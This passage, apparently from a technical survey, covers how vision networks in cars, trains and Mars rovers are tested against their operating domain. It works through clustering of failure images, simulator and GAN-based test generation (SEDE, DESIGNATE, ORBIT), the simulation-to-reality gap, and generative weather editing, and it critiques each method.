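Even the exact values that a simulator records may not be enough to determine whether an image is within the ODD. The landing system's ODD also requires the whole runway to be visible. If cloud hides half the runway in a simulated image, the aircraft's position and attitude can still be ordinary, so kernels built on those six parameters would admit the image. In Kaakai and colleagues' terms, the image is a novelty for that list of parameters, which does not include visibility. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also allows a tester to check ODD membership from the image itself, using properties measured in the pixels or features that a neural network extracts from them.

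## Camera images grouped by learned features, and new images generated inside a group

A neural network can compute an embedding for any image, so a tester can use embeddings to group images that have no record of the weather or the camera's position. The tester can then generate more images that belong to a chosen group. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg developed methods for both steps with IEE, a company that makes car sensors. They wanted to find out why vision networks fail, so their groups contain only images that a network got wrong.

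### From pixels to named groups

Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. Extract features. The tester passes each image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, and keeps 512 numbers that it computes along the way. Engineers call this reuse of a trained network transfer learning.
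2. Reduce the dimensions. A program called UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours among the 512-number embeddings. It then arranges the images as points on a plane so that linked images stay close together.
3. Group by density. The algorithm DBSCAN calls a point a core point if enough points lie within a chosen radius of it. Core points within reach of one another form a cluster, together with any other points within their radius. DBSCAN labels everything else as noise.
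4. Inspect and name. A person looks at some images from each cluster and writes down what they have in common. In an earlier user study by the same team, five random images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause of a failure.

The radius in step 3 can change how the images are grouped. Suppose five images are points on a line at 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and a core point needs at least two points within its radius, counting itself. With a radius of 1.5, the points at 0, 1 and 2 form one group and those at 6 and 7 form another. With a radius of 4, the points at 2 and 6 are within the radius of each other, so all five form a single group. The result also depends on whether a core point counts itself towards the minimum of two. If it doesn't, the points at 6 and 7 have only one neighbour each at the smaller radius, so DBSCAN labels them as noise.

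Attaoui and colleagues choose both settings automatically. They measure the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and set the radius to the distance at the bend in the resulting curve. They then try several values for the minimum number of points and keep the one that gives the highest Silhouette index, a measure of how compact and far apart the groups are.

DBSCAN groups points by density, but UMAP doesn't preserve the density of the original data, as Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge. Two groups that look equally dense on the plane may differ in density in the original embedding. On one task, the researchers found a similar Silhouette index with and without UMAP, so the groups were about equally well separated. UMAP could still have changed which images were grouped together.

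### How this combination won in 2023

The procedure grew out of two earlier tools from the same team. HUDD, from 2021, computes a heatmap for every failing image at every layer of the network under test, showing how much each neuron contributed to the output. It then merges the images with the most similar heatmaps step by step and keeps the layer that gives the tightest groups. SAFE, from 2022, needs only the images. It extracts VGG-16 features, reduces their dimensionality with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method, and groups the images with DBSCAN.

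Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 pipelines to find out which components matter. Each combined one of 11 ways of extracting features, one of three options for reducing their dimensionality (UMAP, PCA or no reduction) and one of three clustering algorithms. The pipelines grouped failures from six vision tasks. Four tasks used simulated images: recognising gaze direction, closed eyes, head pose and a child left alone in a car. The other two, predicting a steering angle and locating other cars, used real road images.

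It is hard to establish why a network fails on an ordinary image, so the researchers produced failures with known causes. They altered images that the network had handled correctly, each in one of nine ways. They covered the face with a hand or a mask, drew sunglasses or ordinary glasses, added noise or blur, darkened the image, shrank it inside a black border, or put an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on the back seat. Not every alteration suits every task, which left 29 combinations of task and alteration.

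The purity of a cluster C is the share of its images that have the most common cause:

P(C) = max over f of |C_f| / |C|

where C_f is the set of images in C with cause f. Coverage here means the share of causes for which at least one cluster consists of at least 90% images with that cause, so it says nothing about how much of an ODD the images cover. The researchers ignored clusters without any altered images. In a further experiment, they varied how often each cause occurred and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18% of the images, the median share.

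| Pipeline | Average purity | Causes covered, of 29 | Purity for infrequent causes | Coverage of infrequent causes | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.3% | 28 | 94% | 85% | 174 |
| ResNet-50, UMAP, DBSCAN | 94.9% | 27 | 87% | 71% | 179 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 90.7% | 29 | 91% | 82% | 161 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 91.0% | 20 | 70% | 46% | 24 |

The networks ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, also trained on ImageNet, each beat VGG-16 on one of the main measures. Attaoui and colleagues still recommend VGG-16 because it was the most reliable overall when some causes were rare. No pipeline did well on causes that made up less than 5% of the images.

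According to the researchers, features from ImageNet networks seem to register blur, noise and darkness, which change a whole picture. A heatmap instead shows which areas drove the output, so two blurred faces with shadows in different places can end up in different groups. Training the ImageNet networks further on each task's own images made the clusters worse, probably because those images were unaltered and the networks lost features that would have distinguished the alterations. UMAP then pulls similar images together and leaves gaps between groups. DBSCAN can find groups of any shape and of very different sizes, whereas K-means tends to produce round groups of similar size and spreads the images of a rare cause among them.

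The test suited this kind of feature, since noise, blur, darkness and shrinking account for 24 of the 29 combinations and the alterations were drastic. Darkening, for example, cut the brightness to 30%. The researchers also tried failures that already existed in three of the tasks, such as heads turned to an angle on the border between two classes. The VGG-16 pipeline still covered every cause, though under a looser definition of coverage, and its purity fell to 87%. HUDD's heatmaps, combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, had the highest purity on these failures, at 92%.

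Neither measure penalises a pipeline for splitting one cause into many clusters. The recommended pipeline produced about six clusters for each cause it covered, and 77 for the eight causes in the head-pose task. Across all the experiments, three-quarters of its clusters had at most 13 images. The smallest had two, and a cluster that small is easily pure. Attaoui and colleagues think the extra clusters add little work, because a person can watch each one as a short animation. That is reasonable for debugging, but a tester who wants to treat clusters as parts of an ODD would find darkness split across several clusters.

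### A network that stands in for a human judge

Two years later, De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, proposed another way to choose among clusterings. They group all the inputs in a dataset, including those that the system under test handles correctly. Their idea is that if two groups are meaningful, a person who has seen examples of both should be able to sort new images between them. A neural network takes the person's place. For each combination of embedding and clustering algorithm, it learns to predict an image's cluster from the original image, and the researchers then test it on images that it hasn't seen. For clusters A and B, their score simplifies to

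½ ( n_AA / |A| + n_BB / |B| )

where |A| is the number of test images from A that the network assigned to either A or B, n_AA is the number of those it assigned to A, and the terms for B work the same way. A coin toss would score about 0.5. The method picks the combination whose hardest pair of clusters has the highest score.

| Dataset | Best embedding | Best clustering | Clusters | Score for the hardest pair |
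|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | SVD | K-means | 90 | 0.941 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | PCA | K-means | 40 | 0.919 |
| Speech by five politicians | t-SNE | K-means | 40 | 0.439 |
| News articles | PCA | BIRCH | 138 | 0.679 |
| Road images | t-SNE | BIRCH | 9 | 0.994 |
| Simulated eyes | LDA | K-means | 27 | 0.920 |

SVD and LDA are linear methods like PCA, t-SNE is a non-linear one, and BIRCH builds a tree of groups. UMAP and HDBSCAN, a close relative of DBSCAN, were also candidates, but neither was ever the best option. These results show that a combination that works for one kind of data may be a poor choice for another. They don't refute the 2023 result, because De Vita and colleagues deliberately left out features from pretrained networks so that the groups wouldn't depend on how well those networks had been trained. The speech clusters had an average score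 of 0.982 over all pairs, but the network did worse than chance on the hardest pair. De Vita and colleagues also found that the Silhouette index and similar measures did not consistently match their network's choices.

Eighty people then did the same task as the network. For each of 15 pairs of clusters, they saw 15 examples from each cluster and sorted new images between the two. On digits, they were right 67% of the time, compared with 92% for the network, and their accuracy correlated fairly strongly with the network's (0.735). On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the network, and the correlation was 0.351, just short of statistical significance. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the network had learned from thousands of images and the photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Still, the evidence that the network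 matches human judgement is weak for photographs, which are closer than digits to what a car's camera records.

The researchers also looked for clusters that expose faults. They used deliberately faulty versions of each network, called mutants, to find how many images it takes to show that a mutant performs worse than the original. On average, images from a few clusters, about 9% of the test data, were enough. A random selection of the same size exposed the fault 65% of the time. For road images, the clusters needed made up 30% of the test data.

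But the method ranked the clusters by the mutant's own errors and added clusters until the fault appeared, so it had to succeed for any fault that the full test set can expose. The experiment shows that errors are concentrated in a few clusters, but a tester with an unfamiliar system would still have to find out which ones.

### Steering a simulator into a cluster

Developers often train a vision network mainly on simulated images, fine-tune it on fewer real ones, and then find real images on which it fails. They have no simulator settings for those images. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) introduces SEDE, a method that searches for such settings. SEDE first sorts the real failures into clusters with HUDD.

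SEDE then needs a way to decide whether a simulated image belongs to a cluster. It takes the cluster's medoid m, the member with the smallest average distance to the others, and its radius r, the distance from the medoid to the farthest member. A new image x belongs if

d(x) = ‖H(x) − H(m)‖ / r ≤ 1

where H is the heatmap in the layer that HUDD selected. Other generators, such as DESIGNATE for street and Mars scenes, use distances between image features instead.

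The simulator produces a face from a list of 13 or 23 parameters, such as the angles of the head and the position of the lamp. A genetic algorithm starts with random lists. It renders an image from each, passes the image through the network under test, computes the heatmap and measures d(x). It then mixes and alters the lists to produce new ones, and tries to minimise

F(x) = 1 − δ(x) if d(x) ≤ 1, and F(x) = d(x) otherwise

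where δ(x), a number between 0 and 1, is the distance from x's parameter list to the nearest other list in the set. An image inside the cluster never scores above 1, and an image outside always does, so the search first moves toward the cluster and then spreads out within it. While any image in the set is still outside, a better new image replaces the one that is farthest away. Once all are inside, a new image competes with its closest neighbour.

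The result is up to 25 varied images. Fahmy and colleagues call them representative, which here means that they are spread over the cluster, in no particular proportion. For each of them, a further search looks for a similar image in the cluster that the network gets wrong. The last search looks for a similar image that the network gets right, which may lie outside the cluster. The simulator's settings provide the correct answer for every image, so nobody has to label them. On average, the searches for one cluster took about 80 hours with a simple simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one.

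### From a cluster to readable rules

A program called PART takes the settings of the failing and successful images and learns a list of if–then rules that separate them. One list for the head-pose task has five rules. Together, they mean that the network fails if the head turns more than 50.34° to one side, or if it turns at least 13.34° and also tilts more than 60°.

PART leaves out any condition that the failing and successful images share. If all the heads look upward, no rule includes that condition, even though looking upward may contribute to the failure. SEDE therefore adds the range of each omitted parameter observed in the failing images, such as the head looking up by more than 10°. These ranges form a box, like the boxes around flight data, so they can include combinations that no failing image had.

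The experiments used two networks that recognise head pose, one for each simulator, and one that locates facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. HUDD sorted the real images on which these networks failed into 31 clusters, and the search generated images for 27 of them. Two established search algorithms, given the same time, did so for 23 and 26. Fahmy and colleagues attribute the missing clusters to their limited control of the simple simulator. In one of the 27 clusters, the search found no image that made the network fail, possibly because the real failures involved jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. Such a miss can alert a tester to a real condition that the simulator may be unable to produce.

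In the remaining 26 clusters, the generated images were closer to the medoid than random failing images from the simulator. The average difference was 81% and 55% for the two head-pose networks and 25% for the landmark network. In all but one cluster, at least one parameter had a variance over 80% lower than in random images, so the images in those clusters did have something in common. Fahmy and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by as much as 80% in the regions that the rules describe, and that retraining on new images from these regions raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

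The membership test is cruder than the clustering because the farthest member sets the radius, so one odd image can make a cluster much larger. If four members lie at distances of 2, 3, 3 and 10 from the medoid, a new image at a distance of 9 belongs to the cluster, although it is much farther out than most members. For the landmark network, the radii ranged from 27 to 75, while random failing images lay on average 42 to 73 from the medoids. Some clusters may therefore accept failing images that have little in common with their members.

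A different test could be based on DBSCAN, accepting a new image if it lies within the chosen radius of a core point. In the earlier example, the group at 0, 1 and 2 has its medoid at 1 and a radius of 1 in SEDE's sense. A new point at 2.5 is 1.5 from the medoid, so SEDE's rule rejects it, but it is only 0.5 from the core point at 2, so the DBSCAN rule accepts it. Attaoui and colleagues suggest combining their best pipeline with SEDE in future work, which would require choosing a rule for which new images belong to a group.

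The readable rules also rest on few examples. PART receives at most 25 failing and 25 successful images per cluster, while the detailed simulator has 23 parameters, so some thresholds may be accidents of the search, and a limit such as 50.34° is less precise than it looks. In the public head-pose dataset, only two people sat close enough to the camera. The researchers used one for training and the other for testing, so every real failure in the head-pose clusters shows the same person.

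### What it takes to call a cluster part of the ODD

A tester can't tell how often a system fails from a cluster of failures alone. Suppose she finds 40 images in which the pedestrian detector missed someone on an unlit side street. If she also has 4,000 similar images on which it succeeded, its failure rate on this group is about 1%. If she has only 10, the rate is 80%. To calculate the rate, she has to group the successes as well, as De Vita and colleagues do.

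The clustering also doesn't take the ODD into account, so a cluster can include images from both inside and outside it. Suppose a head-pose system's ODD includes heads turned by up to 60°. Images at 55° and 70° both satisfy SEDE's rule, but only the first tests the system within its ODD. SEDE's readable rules help here because the tester can compare them with the ODD's limits and restrict the simulator to values the ODD allows.

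Clusters change too easily to serve as fixed parts of a specification. With the same VGG-16 features and UMAP reduction, DBSCAN produced 174 clusters and K-means produced 24. New data can change the clusters, just as a new setting can. If later recordings add points at 3 and 4.5 to the five-point example, the two groups join, even at the smaller radius. SEDE's clusters also depend on the network under test, so retraining the network changes the heatmaps and may move an image into or out of a cluster.

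A cluster's size mostly reflects how people collected the images. If the recording car passes the same junction every morning, that junction may fill a large cluster even if customers rarely drive there. DBSCAN may also label images of rare conditions as noise. A tester could then have an image from every cluster but none of dense fog, because the recordings contained only three foggy images, too few to form a cluster.

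The medoid is a single typical image, so it does not show how the images in a cluster vary. A few random images can also mislead someone who has to name the cluster. If one image in ten shows a child and the rest show adults, five random images include no child 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

To justify calling a cluster part of the ODD, the tester needs evidence from outside the clustering. She can draw random images from the cluster, establish their conditions from weather records, maps or human inspection, and check those conditions against the ODD's rules. If 59 images all satisfy the rules, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the cluster lies inside the ODD, by the same calculation used for failures in a condition cell. She should repeat the check on generated images that the membership test accepts, taking their conditions from the simulator's settings, because these images may lie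 in parts of the cluster that no real image reached.

She should also run the clustering again with another embedding and slightly different settings to see whether the same images stay together. If people who have seen a few examples can't tell which new images belong in the cluster, as often happened with the small photographs, its name probably doesn't describe it. Even if a cluster passes all these checks, she would need a random sample of images from actual use to estimate how often images like these occur.

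Even if every cluster is valid, the clusters cannot show that a test set covers the ODD, because a condition that nobody recorded has no cluster. In a table of named conditions, that condition would appear as an empty cell.

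## City streets and Mars terrain: making simulated images realistic

A simulator can supply the correct answer along with each image, as it did for SEDE's faces. But a network trained on photographs may fail on a simulated image only because the image looks artificial, or pass because a simulated street is tidier than a real one. The simulated location may also be wrong for the system being tested. The roads in AirSim, an open-source driving simulator from Microsoft, resemble US residential areas, so they are of little use for testing cars that will drive in Europe.

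In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) present DESIGNATE, a test generator that tries to change how simulated images look while keeping their labels. A search program chooses the simulator's settings, a GAN redraws the scene in the style of real photographs, and the network under test processes the redrawn image. They tested it on scenes of European city streets and, in a project with the European Space Agency, of the surface of Mars.

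### From simulator settings to a picture

The network under test, DeepLabV3, performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or sky. One version was trained on the 2,975 photographs in the Cityscapes training set, which come mostly from German cities. Another was trained on 16,064 labelled images of Martian ground from the AI4MARS dataset, and distinguishes classes such as soil, sand, bedrock and rocks.

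DESIGNATE repeats five steps:

1. The search program chooses the vehicle's position and direction.
2. The simulator produces the view from there and a segmentation map, in which the colour of each pixel gives its correct class.
3. A GAN called Pix2PixHD draws a realistic picture from the map.
4. The network segments that picture, and the program compares the result with the map.
5. The program chooses new settings, guided by the network's errors and by how much the picture differs from earlier ones.

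The GAN receives only the segmentation map, not the simulated view. It was trained on pairs of real photographs and their segmentation maps, taken from the same dataset as the network's training images. For Mars, the team had to build a simulator because realistic space simulators such as PANGU don't produce segmentation maps.

The network's score on a street picture is the intersection over union (IoU) for cars:

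IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of car pixels the network labels correctly, FP is the number of non-car pixels it labels as car, and FN is the number of car pixels it misses. If a car covers 1,000 pixels and the network labels 900 pixels as car, 800 of them correctly, the score is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200) = 0.73. For the Mars images, the score is the average IoU over all classes.

The search minimises this score and a second number, 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the picture's ResNet-50 features and those of the nearest picture in an archive. If d is below a threshold, the second number becomes 2, which discourages near-copies. Comparing pixels would work poorly because turning the car slightly shifts every pixel even though the scene is the same.

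The algorithm is NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. It starts from five random populations of 12 settings, keeps the one containing the lowest-scoring picture, and runs for 100 generations. A new picture enters the archive if it is far enough from every picture already there. If it is too close, it can replace its nearest neighbour only if the network does worse on the new one.

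Attaoui and colleagues give a threshold of 18 for street pictures and describe it as the median distance between random pictures. This is hard to explain, because no two random street pictures in their results are more than 12.34 apart.

### Which pictures count as relevant

Some settings produce pictures that nobody would want in a test. DESIGNATE gives these a score of 2, worse than any real score, so the search drops them. A picture must satisfy the following rules:

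- In a street scene, cars must cover more than 0% and less than 40% of the picture. Above 40%, the camera is often right beside another vehicle, facing its door, and the lidar of an automated car would normally prevent this.
- The vehicle must be on the road. The team mapped the lanes by hand.
- On Mars, the sky must cover less than 70% of the picture. Representatives of the European Space Agency considered even such a large share realistic.

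The printed formulas penalise pictures inside the two ranges instead of outside them. This contradicts the explanation in the text and is probably a misprint, since the 2025 sequel prints the sky rule correctly.

These rules work like a small piece of an ODD, written in terms of image content and vehicle position. They don't cover weather or time of day.

A further rule, for street scenes only, deals with mistakes by the GAN. If the map shows a car and the GAN doesn't draw it, the network is right to report no car, but the comparison with the map counts an error. Only a person can reliably recognise such pictures, so Attaoui and colleagues use a substitute:

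δ = IoU(simulated view) − IoU(realistic picture)

They had noticed that the network usually does better on the realistic picture, as expected after training on photographs. If it does much worse, something is probably missing from the picture, so DESIGNATE discards it when δ exceeds 0.1. They chose this limit by inspecting 1,000 random pairs and describe it as the third percentile of δ. Presumably they counted from the top, so about 3% of random pairs exceed it.

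The filter can discard a valid picture or keep an invalid one. Suppose the network scores 0.80 on the simulated view of a dark car beside a wall. In the realistic picture, reflections break up the car's outline, and the score falls to 0.50. The filter discards the picture because δ is 0.30, although the car is there and the failure may be real. A plain simulator would miss this kind of failure. Suppose instead that the only car is tiny and distant, the network scores 0.05 on the simulated view, and the GAN leaves the car out. The realistic score is 0 and δ is only 0.05, so a picture without a car stays in the archive as a total failure.

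The second error may be common. In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street pictures, the network found no car pixels. Since these pictures passed the filter, the network can't have scored above 0.1 on the simulated views either. Some of them may show truly difficult scenes. But one car pixel is enough to satisfy the 0% rule, and Attaoui and colleagues themselves suspect that the GAN makes distant cars disappear, because its training photographs contain no cars that small. A minimum car size and a human check of the pictures that score 0 would both help.

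### Results on streets and on Mars

Attaoui and colleagues ran each method ten times. Three of the alternatives were versions of DESIGNATE: one searched only for low scores, one measured distance in pixels, and one used the simulated views without a GAN. A random baseline generated realistic images from random settings. DeepJanus, which also produced the curve-drawn digits, looks for pairs of similar images where the network handles one correctly but fails on the other. The team ran it with and without the GAN. TACTIC changes the weather in existing photographs.

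The table gives median segmentation scores (lower is worse) and median feature distances between pictures (higher means more variety). The last row gives the network's scores on real test photographs.

| Method | Street score | Street distance | Mars score | Mars distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 14.97 | 0.49 | 14.75 |
| Low scores only | 0.67 | 12.83 | 0.54 | 10.59 |
| Pixel distance | 0.76 | 12.67 | 0.52 | 11.92 |
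| No GAN | 0.84 | 12.90 | 0.32 | 16.79 |
| Random settings | 0.85 | 10.99 | 0.64 | 11.36 |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 13.21 | 0.48 | 12.81 |
| DeepJanus with GAN | 0.87 | 12.11 | 0.60 | 9.52 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 10.11 | – | – |
| Real photographs | 0.82 | – | 0.44 | – |

For city streets, DESIGNATE produced the most varied images and clearly lower scores than random settings. Searching only for low scores found somewhat worse failures but less varied images. DeepJanus also reached low scores, but mostly with images of distant cars that covered very few pixels.

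The Mars results are harder to interpret. The raw simulator views had both the lowest scores and the greatest variety, so the version without a GAN did best on the measures that favour DESIGNATE on streets. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to the crude simulator, whose unrealistic images make the network perform poorly. They are probably right, but that means low scores and high measured variety can't show that a generator is good, because sufficiently strange pictures produce both. TACTIC had the same problem with rain and daytime snow, where the median score was about 0.10 in each condition and the pictures showed no visible cars.

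For Mars, the median score was 0.44 on real test photographs, 0.49 on the images DESIGNATE selected for being difficult, and 0.64 on simulated images with random settings. The simulated terrain was therefore much easier than the real terrain, and the search made up most, but not all, of the difference.

### The gain from retraining

The team then added as many as 900 pictures from each method to the original training images, trained the network for another 100 passes through the data, and tested it on real photographs. This is a better check of realism than the scores on generated pictures, because training on unrealistic pictures shouldn't help the network much with real scenes.

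| Added pictures | Street median | Mars median |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| None, extra training only | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Random settings | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| DESIGNATE without GAN | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| DeepJanus | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with GAN | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.90 | 0.53 |

DESIGNATE raised the median score on city streets by eight percentage points, but extra training alone accounts for two of those points and random realistic images for three. The gain was larger where the network had done badly, with the 25th-percentile score rising from 0.62 to 0.80. On Mars, the median rose by nine points, but the 75th-percentile score fell from 0.77 to 0.69.

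Attaoui and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that their images are realistic, arguing that unrealistic ones would have helped little or not at all. Their street results weaken this argument. Raw simulator images raised the median by four points, half of DESIGNATE's gain, and DeepJanus did slightly better without the GAN than with it. On Mars, where the simulator was cruder, raw images did worse than extra training alone. The GAN seems to matter most when the simulator is poor. In any case, a set of images can be useful for training even if some of its failures would never occur on a real street.

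### Two networks with the same gaps

Training the GAN on the network's own dataset helps because the generated images then resemble the network's training images. A failure is therefore less likely to come from an unfamiliar style and more likely from the arrangement of the scene.

The disadvantage is that neither network learns conditions that are missing from the photographs. If the photographs include no dense fog, the network being tested may fail in fog, but the GAN hasn't learned to draw it. The search can't add fog either, because it controls only the vehicle's position and direction, and the segmentation map contains no information about weather or light. If all the photographs show clear days, the generated images can fill at most two of the pedestrian detector's eight condition cells (light and heavy traffic on a clear day), however far apart the images are in feature space.

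The layout has the opposite problem, because the GAN can give a street European surfaces and colours, but the outlines still come from AirSim. The result may be an American suburb with German-looking façades. A validator trained on Cityscapes might accept such an image, but it belongs to the ODD only if the ODD includes streets with that layout.

### Why a failure search gives no failure rate

The same network, simulator and GAN gave very different results depending on how the settings were chosen. The network found no car pixels in at least 25% of the pictures from the search, compared with between 5% and 25% of those from random settings. The first figure shows how well the search worked, and the second describes random positions in a simulated town, where a quiet side street may count as much as a busy junction. Neither is the rate on real streets.

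Weighting can't correct the first figure, because a genetic algorithm doesn't give each picture a known chance of selection. The scenes it reaches depend on which failures it happened to find earlier and what is already in the archive. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make the same point about driving tests in general. Testers can't directly estimate how often failures occur in operation from scenarios they selected to expose those failures.

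The archive is still useful because its varied failures give engineers several weaknesses to investigate. Attaoui and colleagues want people to inspect the images and use their knowledge of the field to judge how likely each situation is.

### Searching without a segmentation map

Many simulators can't supply the correct answer for the task at hand. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, adapt the method to this case and call the result ORBIT. It replaces the score with one of four signs that the network may be wrong:

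- **Flipping:** the program segments a picture and its mirror image and checks whether the results match after mirroring one of them.
- **Noise:** it adds faint random noise and checks whether the result changes.
- **Surprise:** it measures how far the activity of the network's neurons is from the patterns that the training images produced.
- **Dropout:** it segments the picture five times, switching off different random neurons each time, and measures how much the results vary.

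ORBIT also replaces Pix2PixHD with CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired simulated and real images and redraws the simulated view directly.

The experiments used only the Mars network. To compare the four signs fairly, Attaoui and Pastore first kept Pix2PixHD and used the simulator's maps to measure the errors afterwards. The median scores were 0.44 for flipping, 0.48 for noise and 0.50 for surprise, against about 0.50 for DESIGNATE. Dropout scored 0.63, hardly better than random settings at 0.64. After retraining with CycleGAN pictures, the medians on real photographs were 0.50 or 0.51, slightly below DESIGNATE's 0.53.

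Flipping is therefore a surprisingly good guide, but it can't detect consistent errors. If the network mistakes a rock for sand in both the picture and its mirror image, the two results match.

CycleGAN also gives a weaker guarantee that the simulated image's content will be preserved. For example, the search may turn the rover until a small rock comes into view, and the GAN may then leave the rock out. Attaoui and Pastore report that the two GANs led the search to the same areas of the input space, because nearly all clusters contained images from both. But they clustered the simulator's maps instead of the pictures, whose colours would have influenced the grouping, so the result doesn't show that CycleGAN reproduced the scenes faithfully.

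Engineers who use ORBIT still have to label its pictures by hand before they can retrain the network. For safety analysis, Attaoui and Pastore suggest clustering the pictures and labelling about five from each cluster.

### Do simulated failures happen in reality?

A system can pass a test in simulation but fail it in reality, or fail in simulation but work in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the first error false confidence and the second a false alarm. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 132 compared the two directly, but only eight measured how often a system passed, failed or handed over control. They argue that a more realistic image may not change the system's behaviour, while a small timing error can reverse the result of a test in which the car only just brakes in time. They therefore call for benchmarks that run the same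 tests in simulation and in reality and report every combination of results.

Suppose a tester recreates 200 simulated scenes on a test track, with these results:

| | Fails in reality | Passes in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 150 |

The simulated and real results agree in 85% of the scenes. But 20 of the 40 simulated failures are false alarms, and the simulation missed 10 of the 30 real failures. DESIGNATE's filter is meant to reduce false alarms, but it may cause the simulation to miss more real failures.

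A small-scale experiment provides some direct evidence for making simulated images realistic. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four set-ups using a model car on indoor tracks: full simulation, a real car that received simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects blended into its sensor data, and a fully real test. Some failures did not carry over from one set-up to another. Differences in what the sensors received mattered more than differences in how the car moved, and blending virtual objects into real images came closest to the real tests. However, the experiment tested whole driving systems, whereas DESIGNATE tests one picture at a time. If the network misses a car in one frame, it may detect it in the next, before the vehicle has to react.

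Engineers in industry report similar difficulties. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) studied practitioners at several companies, who said that a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing perception. Simulated results can still support comparisons. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for the CARLA simulator, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the change. The paper doesn't claim that the results transfer directly to real roads.

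A tester could measure part of the gap for DESIGNATE with little work. The 500 validation photographs in Cityscapes come with segmentation maps, so the GAN can redraw each scene from its map, and she can run the network on both the photograph and the redrawn image. A table like the one above would show how often the GAN causes a failure or masks one. This test wouldn't show whether AirSim's streets are arranged like real ones, because those simulated streets have no real counterparts to photograph.

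## Railway and road scenes altered by generative models to show chosen conditions

Some generative models take weather or lighting conditions as an input, so a tester can use them to show an existing scene at night or in snow. This is useful when test images are scarce. DESIGNATE's generator has no such input, so a tester can't use it to request a foggy or dark scene.

In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) used generative models to edit pictures from RailSem19 to show chosen conditions. RailSem19 is a public collection of 8,500 front views from trains and trams. Each picture has a segmentation map that assigns its pixels to 19 classes, such as rails, people and vehicles on the track. The collection includes various weather and light conditions, but it doesn't show every scene in all of them.

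### New weather for the same railway line

The generator is Pix2PixHD, the GAN that DESIGNATE used. Besides the segmentation map, which fixes the layout, it receives a style vector for each region of the map, a short list of numbers that describes the region's colours and texture. Decker and colleagues control the weather through these vectors:

1. An encoder network computes a style vector for every region of every training image.
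2. K-means sorts the vectors of each class into ten clusters.
3. People look at the styles that the cluster centres produce and name some of them. For the sky, they include cloudy, sunny and night.
4. To edit a scene, the program replaces a region's vector with the centre of the chosen cluster, and the generator redraws the scene from the same map.

To change the light, Decker and colleagues replace only the sky's vector. Snow also requires new vectors for the plants, the ground, the rails and the trackbed. They can also move gradually from one style to another by mixing two vectors, for example

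z(t) = (1 − t) × z_original + t × z_night

with t rising from 0 to 1.

They present the edits as a way to make a limited set of test images more representative. This is correct in the sense of coverage, because every track layout can now appear in every named condition. But every night picture gets the same style vector for its sky, and that vector is a cluster centre, which represents a typical case. A thousand night pictures can therefore show a thousand layouts with very little variation in the night conditions.

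### What the rail segmentation model got wrong

Decker and colleagues tested PSPNet, a segmentation network. They trained it on 7,140 of the images and kept 1,360 for testing, on which its mean IoU over all classes was 0.65. They then made cloudy, sunny, night and snow versions of each test image, 5,440 new images in all.

The network recognised tracks and trackbeds well in all four versions. It had trouble with trucks, traffic lights and signs. At night, its scores also fell sharply for cars, people, construction sites and other vehicles on the rails. In one scene, the IoU for a vehicle ahead of the train was 0.89 in the original picture and 0.90 after slight darkening, but dropped to 0 as the scene became darker.

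Failing to detect a vehicle on the train's own track at night is a serious fault, but the generated pictures may be responsible, because the vehicle also began to look unnatural as the scene darkened. The generator generally drew sky, vegetation, terrain and rails well, but pictures with buildings, people and cars often had visible defects. Cars and people were also among the objects that the network missed at night. Decker and colleagues recommend that a person inspect such failures one by one.

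In another of their examples, the original picture was already sunny, and the redrawn sunny version looked much the same. Yet the IoU for the rails fell from 0.95 to 0.01 because the network classified them as tram tracks. The weather hadn't changed, so the redrawing must have caused the error. As a control, a tester could first redraw every scene in its own condition, then attribute to the night only the failures that don't appear in that version.

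### Editing the view of a moving car

Decker and colleagues tested single pictures. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead edit the camera's view while a simulated car is driving, so they can see whether a mistake takes the car off the road. At each step, the simulator renders the view, a generative model redraws it, and the driving system chooses a steering angle from the redrawn picture. The simulator then moves the car along the original road with its ordinary physics.

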